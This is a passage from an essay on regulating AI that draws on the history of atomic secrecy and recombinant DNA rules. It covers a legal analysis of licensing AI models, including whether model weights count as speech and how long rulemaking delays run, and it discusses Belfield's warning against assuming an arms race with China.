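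The NIH guidelines had the same gap, but drug companies submitted their plans to NIH anyway, probably because they would one day need the FDA to approve their products. No American agency has to approve an AI model before a company sells it, so AI companies lack that incentive to follow voluntary rules. To create it, Congress would have to set up a licensing agency, which would have little need to rely on grants to enforce its rules.

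### What a licensing law would have to survive

Mark and Scher think licensing is easier to defend constitutionally than secrecy. They examine a system in which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it, and compare it with the licensing of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power stations. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, so one might expect the paper to be optimistic about strict laws, which makes its doubts about classifying research more convincing.

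Mark and Scher argue first that model weights are probably not speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. The courts protected his source code, which people can read and discuss, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code, since people don't use billions of numbers to explain ideas to each other. Courts would probably protect the algorithms that train a model, because engineers write, read and debate them. No court's decision on this question binds the whole country, because the government ended the Bernstein case before it reached the Supreme Court.

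Even if courts did treat models as speech, a licensing law could survive if the agency had clear standards and decided promptly, and if applicants could go to court, where the government would have to justify any refusal. Safety tests would be harder to defend, because a test for whether a model gives out instructions for a biological weapon examines the content of the model's output, and courts are strictest about rules that depend on content. Mark and Scher think such a rule could still pass if it were narrow. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. That reasoning would help a government that wanted to act on a future danger, though a judge might more readily accept a danger from biological weapons than one from AI escaping human control.

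The agency would also need explicit authority from Congress. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Recombinant DNA raised a similar problem in 1977, when Donald Fredrickson's lawyers found that no existing statute clearly covered all the research.

Mark and Scher think speed would be the hardest problem. Before an agency can issue an important rule, the White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final text. If the agency also wants to send companies a standard set of questions, it needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say that approval can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268. A developer could release several models in that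 time.

They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of these steps. NIH's experience partly supports them, because its first guidelines had no procedure for changing the rules and went unchanged for two and a half years. But public comment also lets outsiders find mistakes, and Senator Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. An agency that could rewrite its rules in a week would be open to the same complaint, and companies could more easily influence it without the public noticing. A better compromise might be to let the agency act at once in an emergency but make its order lapse unless it holds a public hearing within a few months.

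### Did the earlier scientists want the opposite?

The atomic scientists and the biologists lobbied Congress mainly to protect research from controls, whereas many AI researchers are asking Congress to impose them. If the precedent is about scientists defending their freedom to work, it supports opponents of AI regulation.

The physicists' arguments in 1945 strengthen this objection. They told Congress that other countries would soon have the bomb, that secrecy would not stop them, and that only free research could keep the United States ahead. People who oppose limits on AI now say much the same about China. Fei-Fei Li worried that SB 1047 would hurt university research, and biologists said something similar about Kennedy's bill. A legislator who finds the scientists of 1945 and 1977 convincing could reasonably vote against the limits on AI that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio support.

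Physicists and AI researchers also differ in how directly their expertise bears on their claims. A physicist who said the May–Johnson bill would disrupt his laboratory was describing his own work, whereas an AI researcher who says a licence would prevent a disaster has to predict what future systems will do and how companies will respond to the law.

The physicists wanted much stricter limits than this objection implies. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the Federation campaigned for, would have put every uranium mine and every dangerous plant under a world authority. Among current AI proposals, only the ban on superintelligence is comparably strict. The scientists also supported McMahon's ban on private ownership of fissionable material.

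Physicists had tried to limit their own research even earlier. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes the hopes and fears that the discovery of fission aroused during 1939, six years before anyone had a bomb. That spring one group made a concerted attempt to restrict knowledge of chain reactions (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*), but the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later. In remarks published in 1955, after his death, Enrico Fermi said that secrecy "was started by physicists", and gave Leo Szilard most of the credit. AI researchers who want to act before a disaster are more like the physicists of 1939 than those of 1945, because the physicists of 1939 were also acting on a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

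The reply accurately describes what the physicists believed. They wanted research to be free and dangerous production to be strictly controlled, and those aims are consistent. Their principle is harder to apply to AI, because research and production overlap. A company that trains a larger model to find out what it can do has made the model by the end of the experiment. In recombinant DNA research, too, the experiment itself created the new organism, and the biologists responded with rules about how to do experiments. On this point their guidelines are a better precedent for AI than anything in the Atomic Energy Act.

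The reply works less well as a prediction. The physicists failed to get the international limits they wanted. Congress passed the domestic monopoly, but no private atomic industry existed to fight it. The biologists' guidelines started as limits that researchers had largely written for themselves. Neither episode shows scientists winning strict controls against an established industry, which AI researchers who want binding limits may have to do.

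### Szilard and the mistaken race

Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst both worried at the September hearing that China would not slow down if the United States did. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) uses the history of the atomic scientists to warn against assuming this. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a full bomb programme. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. The Manhattan Project's scientists kept racing against Germany after that, and Belfield thinks they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

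His second example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who later became a whistleblower, worked on nuclear strategy believing this. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

Belfield's lessons for AI researchers are to make sure a rival is racing before they support a race, to be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that governments cannot build such technology without them. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from telling his colleagues why he left.

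Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that in 1939 the scientists could not have known what Germany would decide, and that a German monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Belfield agreed that starting the project was defensible, and put more weight on the failure to stop once better information arrived. Another reader said Belfield had chosen cases that suited him, since American officials had also made the opposite mistake by expecting the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb. Belfield answered that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to show which mistake is more common. Given that concession, his argument gives senators a reason to check whether China is racing, but not to assume that it isn't.

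Chinese companies such as DeepSeek plainly build advanced models. It is harder to tell whether China's government would press on towards superintelligence if the United States accepted limits. Senators argued about this at the September hearing, but neither side offered direct evidence. Belfield suggests watching where large numbers of chips go, how much governments spend, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. The audits and incident reports in the current American bills would produce little of this information, because they apply to companies that Congress can regulate.
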